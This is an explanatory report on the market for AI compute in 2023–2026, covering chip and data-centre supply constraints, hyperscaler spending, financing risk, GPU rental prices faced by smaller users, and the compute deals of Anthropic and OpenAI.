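# Competition for scarce AI compute, and who carries the risk of building it

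## How AI compute is built, bought and shared out

AI compute is the processing capacity of AI chips in data centres. AI developers need it for research, training (the long calculation that produces a model) and inference (running the finished model when someone uses it). Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs most of these GPUs. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively.

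AI labs are companies that develop leading AI models. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their compute, mainly from hyperscalers. Hyperscalers are the owners of the largest data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in many counts, Oracle. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. All these companies compete for a limited supply of chips, memory and data centres, often by promising money years before the compute exists.

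### From chip factory to rented machine

GPUs are made on silicon wafers in chip factories, or fabs. Nvidia outsources manufacturing, mainly to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also makes chips for Nvidia's rival AMD. In April 2026, TSMC (2026) told analysts that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. The manufacturing process has to be developed first. Including that development, reaching volume production takes more than five years, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and five to seven for the generation due in 2028.

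Each processor then needs fast memory right beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips made in the same factories as ordinary memory. A further step, advanced packaging, joins the HBM to the processor. Venkat Somala found in *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, that packaging and HBM held back AI chip production in 2025, while the processors themselves did not. The main constraint may since have changed. In April 2026 an analyst told TSMC's management that customers were calling wafers the biggest constraint, although TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* still described packaging as scarcer than wafers.

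Server assemblers build the packaged chips into machines with networking and ordinary processors. Nvidia and other chip companies often book revenue when they deliver to the assembler, so their sales figures include chips that are not yet in use. Cloud companies can install the servers fairly quickly once they arrive. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that first income came about three months after delivery, and by the end of that year it reported "within weeks".

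At this end of the chain, the site takes the longest. A data centre needs land, a connection to enough electricity and a building, which the industry calls the shell. An AI data centre typically draws about twice the combined maximum power of its chips, because the other equipment and the cooling need electricity too. Nvidia (2026), in its report for the quarter to July, called expanding land, power and shells "a complex, multi-year process", with regulatory, technical and construction obstacles. A developer therefore has to commit to a site well before the chips that will fill it leave the factory.

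At the end of the supply chain, the owner either uses the machines or rents them out. Small customers can rent by the hour, while large AI labs tend to sign multi-year contracts. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute through such contracts.

### Why supply hardly responds within a year

If demand for AI chips jumped next January, a fab approved that month would reach full output three to five years later, on TSMC's timetable. Within the year, TSMC could only get more from what it already has. It is converting machinery from 5-nanometre to the newer 3-nanometre production (the numbers are labels for manufacturing processes), shifting work between older and newer lines, raising the output of each fab and asking equipment suppliers to deliver early.

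TSMC is also building new fabs. It used to stop adding capacity to a chip generation once it had reached its target, but in April 2026 it announced an exception for 3 nanometres, with new fabs to start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half and in Japan in 2028. By October it had added another fab in Taiwan for 2028 and brought Arizona forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of its earnings call. Although the Arizona building was already complete and TSMC was installing the equipment, money and urgency shortened the schedule only slightly. TSMC also raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, most of which will produce chips in later years.

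On the same October call, TSMC said its capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year and predicted that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, in the Korean outlet iNews24.

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It can grow this quickly because newer chips do far more work than older ones, and because AI chips can take factory capacity that would otherwise serve other products. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026 while its smartphone revenue fell 4%. But earlier investment has largely fixed how fast compute can grow, so when demand grows faster, the market adjusts through prices, queues and older contracts.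 That seems to be happening. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in mid-2026, in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Access to scarce chips depends a good deal on planning ahead. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, insists that the company does not "play favorites" among customers. TSMC sizes its factories using the product plans that customers share years in advance and talks with the cloud companies that buy from those customers, so a buyer with a credible multi-year plan has an advantage even without favouritism. TSMC itself risks opening a fab during a slump, and in 2026 it sent staff to American data centre sites to check on construction and power supply.

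### Owning, renting and using

A neocloud can own a GPU and rent it to Microsoft, which rents it on to a software company. Each of the three "has" the compute in some sense, but statistics usually count it under only one of them.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure is based on specifications, but a chip's real usefulness depends on the job.

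Epoch AI calculated from its records of chip purchases that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the total, equivalent to some 5 million H100s. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad. The data run to the end of 2025 and do not cover every chip.

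Ownership in these figures means something close to control. When an AI lab rents from a cloud company, Epoch AI credits the compute to the cloud company. It may also credit a technology company with a data centre that outside investors partly own or that is collateral for a loan. Epoch therefore advises against using the shares to understand a company's assets in a financial sense. A hyperscaler with a large share of the chips does not necessarily bear the same share of the losses if those chips stand idle.

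Shares of use are harder to estimate, because most labs do not publish their capacity. In May 2026 Epoch put OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and described the figure as more tentative than its usual work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed in September with a range for each of five labs:

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
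| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent, SpaceX |

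The OpenAI figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts those gigawatts into chips using Nvidia's sales mix, and a separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar total, 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure starts from a rival's guess of 1.4 gigawatts, which OpenAI gave in a memo to investors.

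The September medians for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the total depends on how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running and the two labs used 18% of them. If it takes two quarters, the total drops to 12 million and their share rises to 24%. Uncertainty about installation times therefore affects the estimated share about as much as uncertainty about the labs' compute does. All five labs in the table used about 38% of the 16 million. The rest serves advertising and recommendation systems, smaller AI developers, science, and other GPU workloads.

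The same chip can count towards both shares. Amazon's data centre campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium chips at the end of 2025. They count towards the hyperscalers' 71% because Amazon owns them, and towards Anthropic's use because Anthropic is probably the main or only user. Ownership can be concentrated while use is spread out, and the two can change at different speeds. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while compute worldwide grew threefold. Epoch calculated that if two labs had a 20% share and grew fourfold a year while the world total grew threefold, their share would double in two and a half years.

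### The scale of the spending

Capital spending is money for long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their full-year guidance totals $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Some of this spending is not for AI, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

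All four expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. The market research firm TrendForce counts nine companies, adding Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reported that TrendForce forecasts spending of $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. TrendForce has raised its forecast for 2027 growth from 50% to 60%.

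The spending now strains even companies of this size. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Capital spending also leaves out what companies have promised but not yet paid. At the end of September, Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its capital spending for the year, and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not begun.

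### Where the money can be lost

A hypothetical neocloud borrows $100 million to fill a data centre with servers and expects to rent them out for $25 million a year over six years. Its plan can fail in four ways.

When construction runs late, the neocloud waits longer for income while interest on its loan keeps building up. If the customer pays only once the servers work, a six-month delay costs the neocloud $12.5 million in rent and leaves the customer without compute it had counted on. Delays affect large companies too. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

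Unused capacity means the servers work but too few customers want them. If customers rent only 60% of the machines, the neocloud takes in $15 million a year, but its loan payments stay the same.

A fall in rental prices does similar damage even when every machine is busy. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024, before GPU prices rose again in 2026. A 40% fall would leave the neocloud with the same $15 million a year. A related risk is a fall in residual value, which is what a chip or data centre is still worth when a lease or loan ends. Google writes off its data centres over seven to forty years and its servers over six, but newer chips can make old ones uneconomic sooner. Nvidia's GB200 chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s but draws only about 1.4 times as much power, so where electricity is short, an owner gets more computing from each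 megawatt by replacing the older chip.

The last danger is that a customer cannot pay. Suppose an AI lab rents the whole data centre for four years and runs out of money after two, still owing $50 million. If the neocloud finds a new tenant at 40% less, it collects $30 million over the remaining two years and is $20 million short.

Contracts determine who bears these losses, though they cannot remove them. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. A customer that commits in advance to buy a project's output is called its offtaker, and lenders look closely at who the offtaker is and at the contract's length, or tenor. In the example, a four-year take-or-pay contract protects the neocloud from idle machines and falling prices until the end of year four, but not in years five and six. During the first four years, the neocloud depends instead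 on one customer staying solvent, so a promise from a young company that loses money protects it much less than the same promise from Microsoft would.

A backstop addresses that weakness. It is a promise by a financially strong company to pay or to buy if the expected customer does not. A backstop covering the last two years of the lab's contract would move the $20 million loss from the neocloud and its lender to the company that gave the backstop. Backstops can be very large. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio. Most have limits, such as a cap, an end date or a condition that the building must be ready, and the owner bears any loss outside those limits.

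With prepayment, the buyer pays before delivery, and the seller can use the money to fund new capacity without borrowing as much. The buyer gets a place in the queue but takes on the risk that the seller will deliver late or fail, or that the buyer will no longer need what it paid for by the time it arrives.

Nvidia argues that AI labs and neoclouds have plenty of demand but lack the credit to sign long contracts and borrow cheaply, so it backs some of them with its own credit. Nvidia also sells the chips that these deals pay for. The question is whether advance commitments by large, rich companies get compute built that would otherwise not exist, or mostly decide who gets a fixed supply and who takes the losses. The evidence in each of nine cases from 2023 to 2026 is who committed the money, who loses it if demand falls, and what happened to prices and access for everyone else.

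## The GPU rental market in 2026: prices and terms for smaller users

A startup that needs a few hundred GPUs for a few months has little use for a five-year contract and usually lacks the credit to sign one. It rents what is left on the open market at the going price. If large buyers' commitments leave less compute for everyone else, smaller users like this should be the first to face higher rents or stricter terms. They faced both in 2026, although large buyers were only one of several causes.

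### Rents since 2023

H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour, and the price went above $8 during the 2023 shortage, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. Startups were raising money on the promise of a model and needed chips to train one before their next funding round. Renters who could commit for a year seem to have paid much less.

The longest public price series comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. The table's figures come from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The middle column gives the price range for one-year contracts, excluding the cheapest 25% and the most expensive 25%. The last column is a broader average that combines many cloud companies' prices with a survey of contracts.

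| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour | Composite H100 index, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | not given |

The midpoint of the one-year range rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, with most of the increase in February and March. By May it had reached about $2.65, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*.

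On 7 September 2026, an Nvidia H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the index of Ornn, a platform for trading compute. That was 22% more than a month earlier, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Few people expected the price of older chips to rise. When Nvidia brought out Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200 (together called Hopper), its chief executive Jensen Huang joked that once Blackwell shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away", as SemiAnalysis reported at the time. Blackwell did make computing cheaper, which should have lowered the value of the older chips.

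Blackwell rents rose even faster. They reached $4.08 an hour in mid-April, up 48% in 60 days, according to Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist. Tunguz also reported that the price of the B200, a common Blackwell chip, rose on Ornn's index from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. The B200 price on that index reached $6.75 by early September and peaked on 8 November at just under $10, more than four times the March price.

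By late November, the B200's rent had slipped 9% from its peak to $9.07. The H200 had fallen 16% to $6.53, and the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had fallen 24% to $10.87, according to the Chinese news report *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). In early December the B200 was $8.92. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026) described the market as broadly stable after a one-off dip in hourly rentals.

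### Who measures the price

Most GPU rentals, by value, are private contracts of six months or more, and nobody has to publish their prices. Every month, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers, and reports the middle half of the prices they give. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that the firm checks the answers against actual transactions, a few of which it arranges itself.

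The table shows why the survey is useful, because an index of listed prices can miss a shortage. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of one-year contracts rose 38% while the composite index fell by four cents. That index draws heavily on prices from cloud companies' own systems, with hyperscalers weighted most. Cloud companies tend to keep hourly prices unchanged for long periods while the share of machines rented changes. H100s rented by the hour cost $2.20–3.00 in every month from October to January, and were sold out from February.

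The survey is also limited by its wide range and its assumption that the customer prepays 25% of the contract. If sellers start asking for half or all of the money in advance, the renter gets a worse deal but the index does not change.

SemiAnalysis also has a stake in this market. It sells detailed price data, helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, brokers some of the deals and advises lenders and investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into neoclouds. Lenders lend more readily when rents hold up, so the firm has some reason to see the market as strong. But its record in 2026 does not look one-sided. In spring it correctly predicted that rents would keep rising. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on the rental market, reports that in late November the firm told clients it saw signs of a broader cooldown.

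Ornn builds its index from completed rentals rather than a survey. It also sells data and has a business in compute trading, so it is no more disinterested than SemiAnalysis. In the three months to early December, Ornn's B200 price rose 40%, from $6.38 to $8.92, while SemiAnalysis recorded only a modest increase. Advertised prices also differ from what people pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53.

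Some of the reported prices are hard to reconcile. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and in September Ornn put the H100 at about 70% of the H200's price. Unless the indices cover quite different deals, it is hard to explain how one could rent for $2.74 in October and the other for $6.53 in November. A single quoted price is best read as a rough guide.

### Short, medium and long contracts

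The market divides by contract length. For terms of up to three months, customers can rent by the hour ("on demand"), take cheaper "spot" machines that the cloud company can reclaim, or sign a short contract. Much of this capacity is left over after longer contracts are filled, although some companies, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in short-term rental. Short terms suit developers, experiments and sudden bursts of demand.

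Startups and smaller AI labs rent most of their compute on contracts of three months to three years. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive sign of a shortage because it reflects both demand from ordinary customers and extra demand from large buyers whose long contracts don't supply enough.

AI labs dominate the four- and five-year contracts. One deal may cover 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The lab gets a large block of compute and a say in its design, and the neocloud fills a data centre with one customer. Often a hyperscaler signs the contract and rents the machines to the lab. Lenders favour these contracts because a creditworthy customer's payments cover the loan, as Meta's do for one of CoreWeave's loans.

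Long contracts cost much less per hour. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, October 2026) compares what neoclouds earned per megawatt per year. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, and recent three-year contracts at IREN, another neocloud, brought in over $20 million. Five-year contracts brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Timing explains part of the gap, since the cheapest contract, IREN's with Microsoft, dates from 2025, before rents rose.

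Renters also pay a higher hourly rate for a shorter commitment. Per megawatt, a six-month customer at CoreWeave's rate owes a total of $20 million, while a five-year customer owes between $49 million and $94 million. A startup pays two to four times the five-year customer's hourly rate because it cannot commit to the larger total, or would be reckless to do so.

The boundaries between these groups have weakened, to the disadvantage of smaller users. AI labs have rented on shorter contracts to fill gaps while their large new data centres start up, and they have also renewed old contracts. If a lab that signed a three-year contract for 10,000 H100s in 2023 renews it in 2026, those GPUs don't return to the market, where many smaller customers could have bid for them. SemiAnalysis heard of H100 contracts renewed at the price first agreed two or three years earlier, which is remarkable for ageing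 hardware, and of some extended for four years, into 2028. Renewing made sense for the labs because H100s can still be the best value for training. As a result, old chips did not become cheap for the smaller users waiting to rent them.

### What smaller users faced

In early 2026 the main difficulty was finding GPUs. SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, a small cluster by industry standards, and half of the providers it asked had none left. Some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to start before August or September. On Amazon's cloud, customers competed for spot B200s at $14 an hour. Some renters sublet parts of their clusters.

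Smaller users who found GPUs got worse terms. By July, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year contracts, and some of those demanded up to 100% of the contract value in advance (*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*). Startups with cash wanted large clusters for short periods, to reach their next funding round. They got longer contracts, fewer GPUs or a different model of GPU, and distant start dates.

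For a company whose cost of capital is 12% a year, paying twelve months of rent on the first day instead of month by month adds about 6% to the bill. Prepayment also shifts risk to the customer. At $6.75 an hour, the one-year price that Nishball and colleagues assumed for a GB300, a single GPU brings in about $59,000 in a year. They report that demand was strong enough for some neoclouds to set a prepayment that covered the entire cost of the cluster. The customer, perhaps a two-year-old startup, has then financed the machines, and the neocloud still owns them after the year. In these deals, smaller firms were carrying risks that, according to the usual defence of large buyers, only large buyers can carry.

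Inference providers, which run AI models for other companies, would rather go without compute than sign for more than a year, according to Nishball and colleagues. That makes sense if their own customers can leave at short notice. One provider, Baseten, learned in May that the rent on its B200s would rise from $2.63 to $5.10 an hour when its contract came up for renewal in October. Its chief executive, Tuhin Srivastava, also said that buying 1,000 GPUs now meant waiting 12 to 15 months, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026).

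The shortage also affected services used by people who never rent a GPU. By April it was causing outages at Anthropic and had forced OpenAI to cancel products, according to Tunguz. Between late August and late November, the rental price of a B200 rose 48% while the price of Anthropic's tokens fell 49%, according to Parekh. Small companies that buy tokens from a lab were better off in November than in August, but those that rent GPUs and sell tokens in competition with the labs were paying more and probably charging less.

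The evidence about universities is thinner. A research grant is a fixed sum, so higher rents reduce the work it pays for. At $1.70 an hour, $500,000 buys 294,000 hours on an H100, enough to run 34 GPUs for a year. At $2.35 it buys 213,000 hours, or 24 GPUs. Academic budgets are badly suited to a market where providers want a year's rent in advance.

Public compute programmes protect researchers from this to different degrees. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation launched in 2024, gives researchers time on government supercomputers and cloud credits from companies. The credits are much less useful when the cloud has no GPUs available, even if the listed price stays the same. Researchers can avoid the rental market altogether by using a publicly owned machine such as Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, each roughly equal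 to an H100. Its users wait in a queue instead of paying market rents, but the whole machine has about 0.3% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### How much of the rise did the labs cause?

Large buyers can raise prices for everyone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 units of compute are all in use and no more can arrive this year. Large buyers now want another 10 units at any price, so everyone else has to give up 10. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, meaning that a 10% price rise makes buyers want 5% less, the price has to rise by about 20% to make them give up 10%.

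That result assumes all 100 units are open to bidding. If long contracts already cover 60 of them, the 10 units have to come out of the remaining 40. The other users must give up a quarter of what they have, and by the same rule the price rises about 50%. The rule is only accurate for small changes, and the true rise could be larger. The more compute the labs hold under long contracts, the more each new order raises prices in the rest of the market.

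The answer also depends on supply being fixed. If the large buyers' orders lead to 10 extra units being built within the year, the price does not change. Nobody has a good measurement of the elasticity, and if it is 1, the 20% in the first example becomes 10%.

Rental prices rose 38% in five months. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 19% increase in demand would explain the rise. If all compute had been open to bidding, the labs would have had to take an additional 19% of the world's running capacity, about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic were using in total at the end of 2025, which is implausible in five months. If only 40% was open to bidding, about 8% of world capacity would have been enough, which is large but not absurd. Whether the labs alone could have caused the price increase therefore depends on how much compute was open to bidding, and there is no good public figure for that.

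The labs' demand for compute surged. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later, and every extra customer needs compute. But rapid growth at the labs had not raised rental prices before. OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world total in 2025, yet the price of a one-year H100 rental kept falling until October. Supply was growing fast enough to meet the labs' orders.

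Open models are a second possible explanation. Anyone can download and run them, and companies that do so usually rent the GPUs. SemiAnalysis saw demand for H100s firm up in late 2025, before the surge at the labs, and attributed this to open models and growing inference. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* supports this idea. It found that the cheapest open model of similar ability completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed one, which keeps older GPUs useful. Many of the companies renting GPUs to run open models are small, so smaller users were partly competing with each other.

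Supply also fell short. Memory chip prices rose sharply in January, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because they were no longer financially viable. More expensive memory raises the rent on H100s that are already running because fewer new machines compete with them, even though their operating costs don't change. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since rents began to climb at the end of January. SemiAnalysis gives no figure for the delayed or abandoned clusters, so the size of the effect is unknown.

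Expecting a shortage, neoclouds ordered hardware early to avoid the next price rise and renters held on to their on-demand machines, which made the shortage worse. The 95% figure in Sherman's (2026) opinion piece, *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle while AI startups can't get compute*, deserves some scepticism, but a company that doubts it could get GPUs again after giving them up has good reason to keep paying for idle ones.

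Tunguz noticed that every major model release since September 2025 came shortly before or at the same time as a jump in B200 rental prices. This is weak evidence that the labs caused the jumps, because they release models so often that a price jump at almost any time would have fallen near a release.

The labs' surge probably explains a good part of the rise in February and March. It doesn't easily explain the order of events on its own, because open models had already tightened the market and some expected supply was lost in January.

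The labs and hyperscalers may have had a more lasting effect on what gets built. According to Nishball and colleagues, lenders would finance little except five-year contracts backed by a hyperscaler, so a neocloud that wanted to serve many small customers on short contracts struggled to borrow. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in October that neoclouds without long-term customers were finding it harder to raise money, as 李 reported in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*. Some neoclouds' unsecured bonds were yielding nearly 15%. High rents would normally attract new supply for the people paying them, but much of the new capacity went to customers with five-year contracts, and those who paid the highest hourly prices had the least influence over what was built.

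### When large buyers order too much

The same dependence helped smaller users in 2024 and 2025. Investors had put tens of billions of dollars into GPUs during the 2023 shortage. When the GPUs arrived, cloud companies had far more than customers wanted, so they cut prices to keep them rented before Blackwell came out. In late 2023, a startup renting 64 H100s on a one-year contract paid about $3 an hour per GPU, or $1.7 million a year. By October 2025 the same cluster cost about $950,000 a year.

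Terms improved for renters too. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis advised owners to sign long contracts to protect themselves from falling rents, and noted that customers might prefer short ones for the same reason. Owners bore the loss as rents fell. A neocloud that had planned on $4.70 an hour could get less than half of that on a one-year contract by the end of 2024. Rents would have fallen somewhat even without a glut, as newer chips arrived. But the extra machines were already there, and their owners would have lost more by leaving them idle than by renting them out at low prices.

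Something similar may have started in November 2026. SpaceX, which rents GPUs to Anthropic and Google, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what its largest customers pay. Anthropic decided not to renew its contract for about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American rules against Chinese companies renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia may also free some of that capacity for other customers.

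So far smaller users have gained little. In early December, renting a B200 still cost nearly four times as much as in March. How quickly they gain more depends partly on the large buyers' contracts. Either side can end SpaceX's agreements with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could return its chips and SpaceX could offer them to someone else. Under a five-year take-or-pay contract, a lab's spare machines reach other users only if the lab sublets them. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some AI startups are already quietly trying to sublet servers they no longer need.

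## Anthropic and OpenAI: how two AI labs secured compute

An AI lab has to order compute a year or more before it knows how many customers it will have. A lab that orders too little has to rent whatever it can find at high prices or turn customers away, while one that orders too much pays for idle machines. OpenAI ordered heavily from the start. Anthropic ordered less until 2026 and then bought in a hurry.

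### OpenAI's lead

OpenAI roughly tripled its data centre capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold over the two years, by Epoch AI's estimate. It also added two suppliers, Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

Anthropic spent much less than OpenAI, as the reported cloud bills below show. Yet OpenAI's memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and that the Amazon and Google chips it rents may cost less than Nvidia's. OpenAI wrote the memo to show off its lead, so if its estimate for Anthropic is biased, it is more likely to be too low than too high.

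| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud spending, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Cloud spending, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Compute spending, 2026 | about $50 billion planned for the year | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |
| Compute, end of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | about 385,000 | about 209,000 |
| Data centre power, end of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | about 1.4 gigawatts |
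| Outside forecasts of power, end of 2026 | 5–6 gigawatts | 5–6 gigawatts |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented Anthropic's lower spending as prudence. In December 2025 he said some players were "YOLO-ing", slang for taking reckless risks, as Kim recounts in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Investors seemed to agree for a while. In early April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending was reducing demand for its shares. But Kim thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been right and Anthropic would probably be hurt by underestimating demand.

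### Anthropic's rush in 2026

By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, about five times the December rate. Amodei told developers that month that the company could grow 80-fold in a year, according to the New York Times report that Parekh quotes in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. Demand for the coding tool Claude Code and the office assistant Cowork surprised the company, The Information reported in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

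Those deals cover 14.8 gigawatts, about ten times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google and signed one with CoreWeave. Amazon is to supply up to 5 gigawatts of its Trainium chips, and about 1 gigawatt is due online during 2026. Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPU chips, is to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of them between 2027 and 2031, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

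Most of that capacity did not exist yet, and Anthropic needed compute within weeks, so it rented some from a competitor. Elon Musk's AI lab xAI had built two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and had since become part of SpaceX. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* puts the deal at about 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs. The rent was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) puts the total rent for the full term at about $42.5 billion, excluding the two discounted months.

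Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium for compute at Colossus. It estimates that Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If Anthropic's rent of $15 billion a year covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.71 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with $2.10–2.70 for one-year H100 contracts. The true price is lower because the rent also covers part of Colossus 2, but the size of that part is not public.

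SpaceX told investors that the deal let it earn money from idle compute. Anthropic therefore paid to use existing chips that SpaceX was not fully using, rather than to build Colossus 1. Anthropic got them within weeks, sooner than any new data centre could have been built. The deal also gave Anthropic the whole site, which SpaceX could have divided among many smaller renters.

By October, Anthropic's rental agreements with SpaceX had quickly grown to a value of up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that the monthly rent rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything.

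Anthropic paid more for compute because it bought late. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute and booked $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme. The company said short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than the same compute under a multi-year contract. Short-term compute made up about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill for the quarter.

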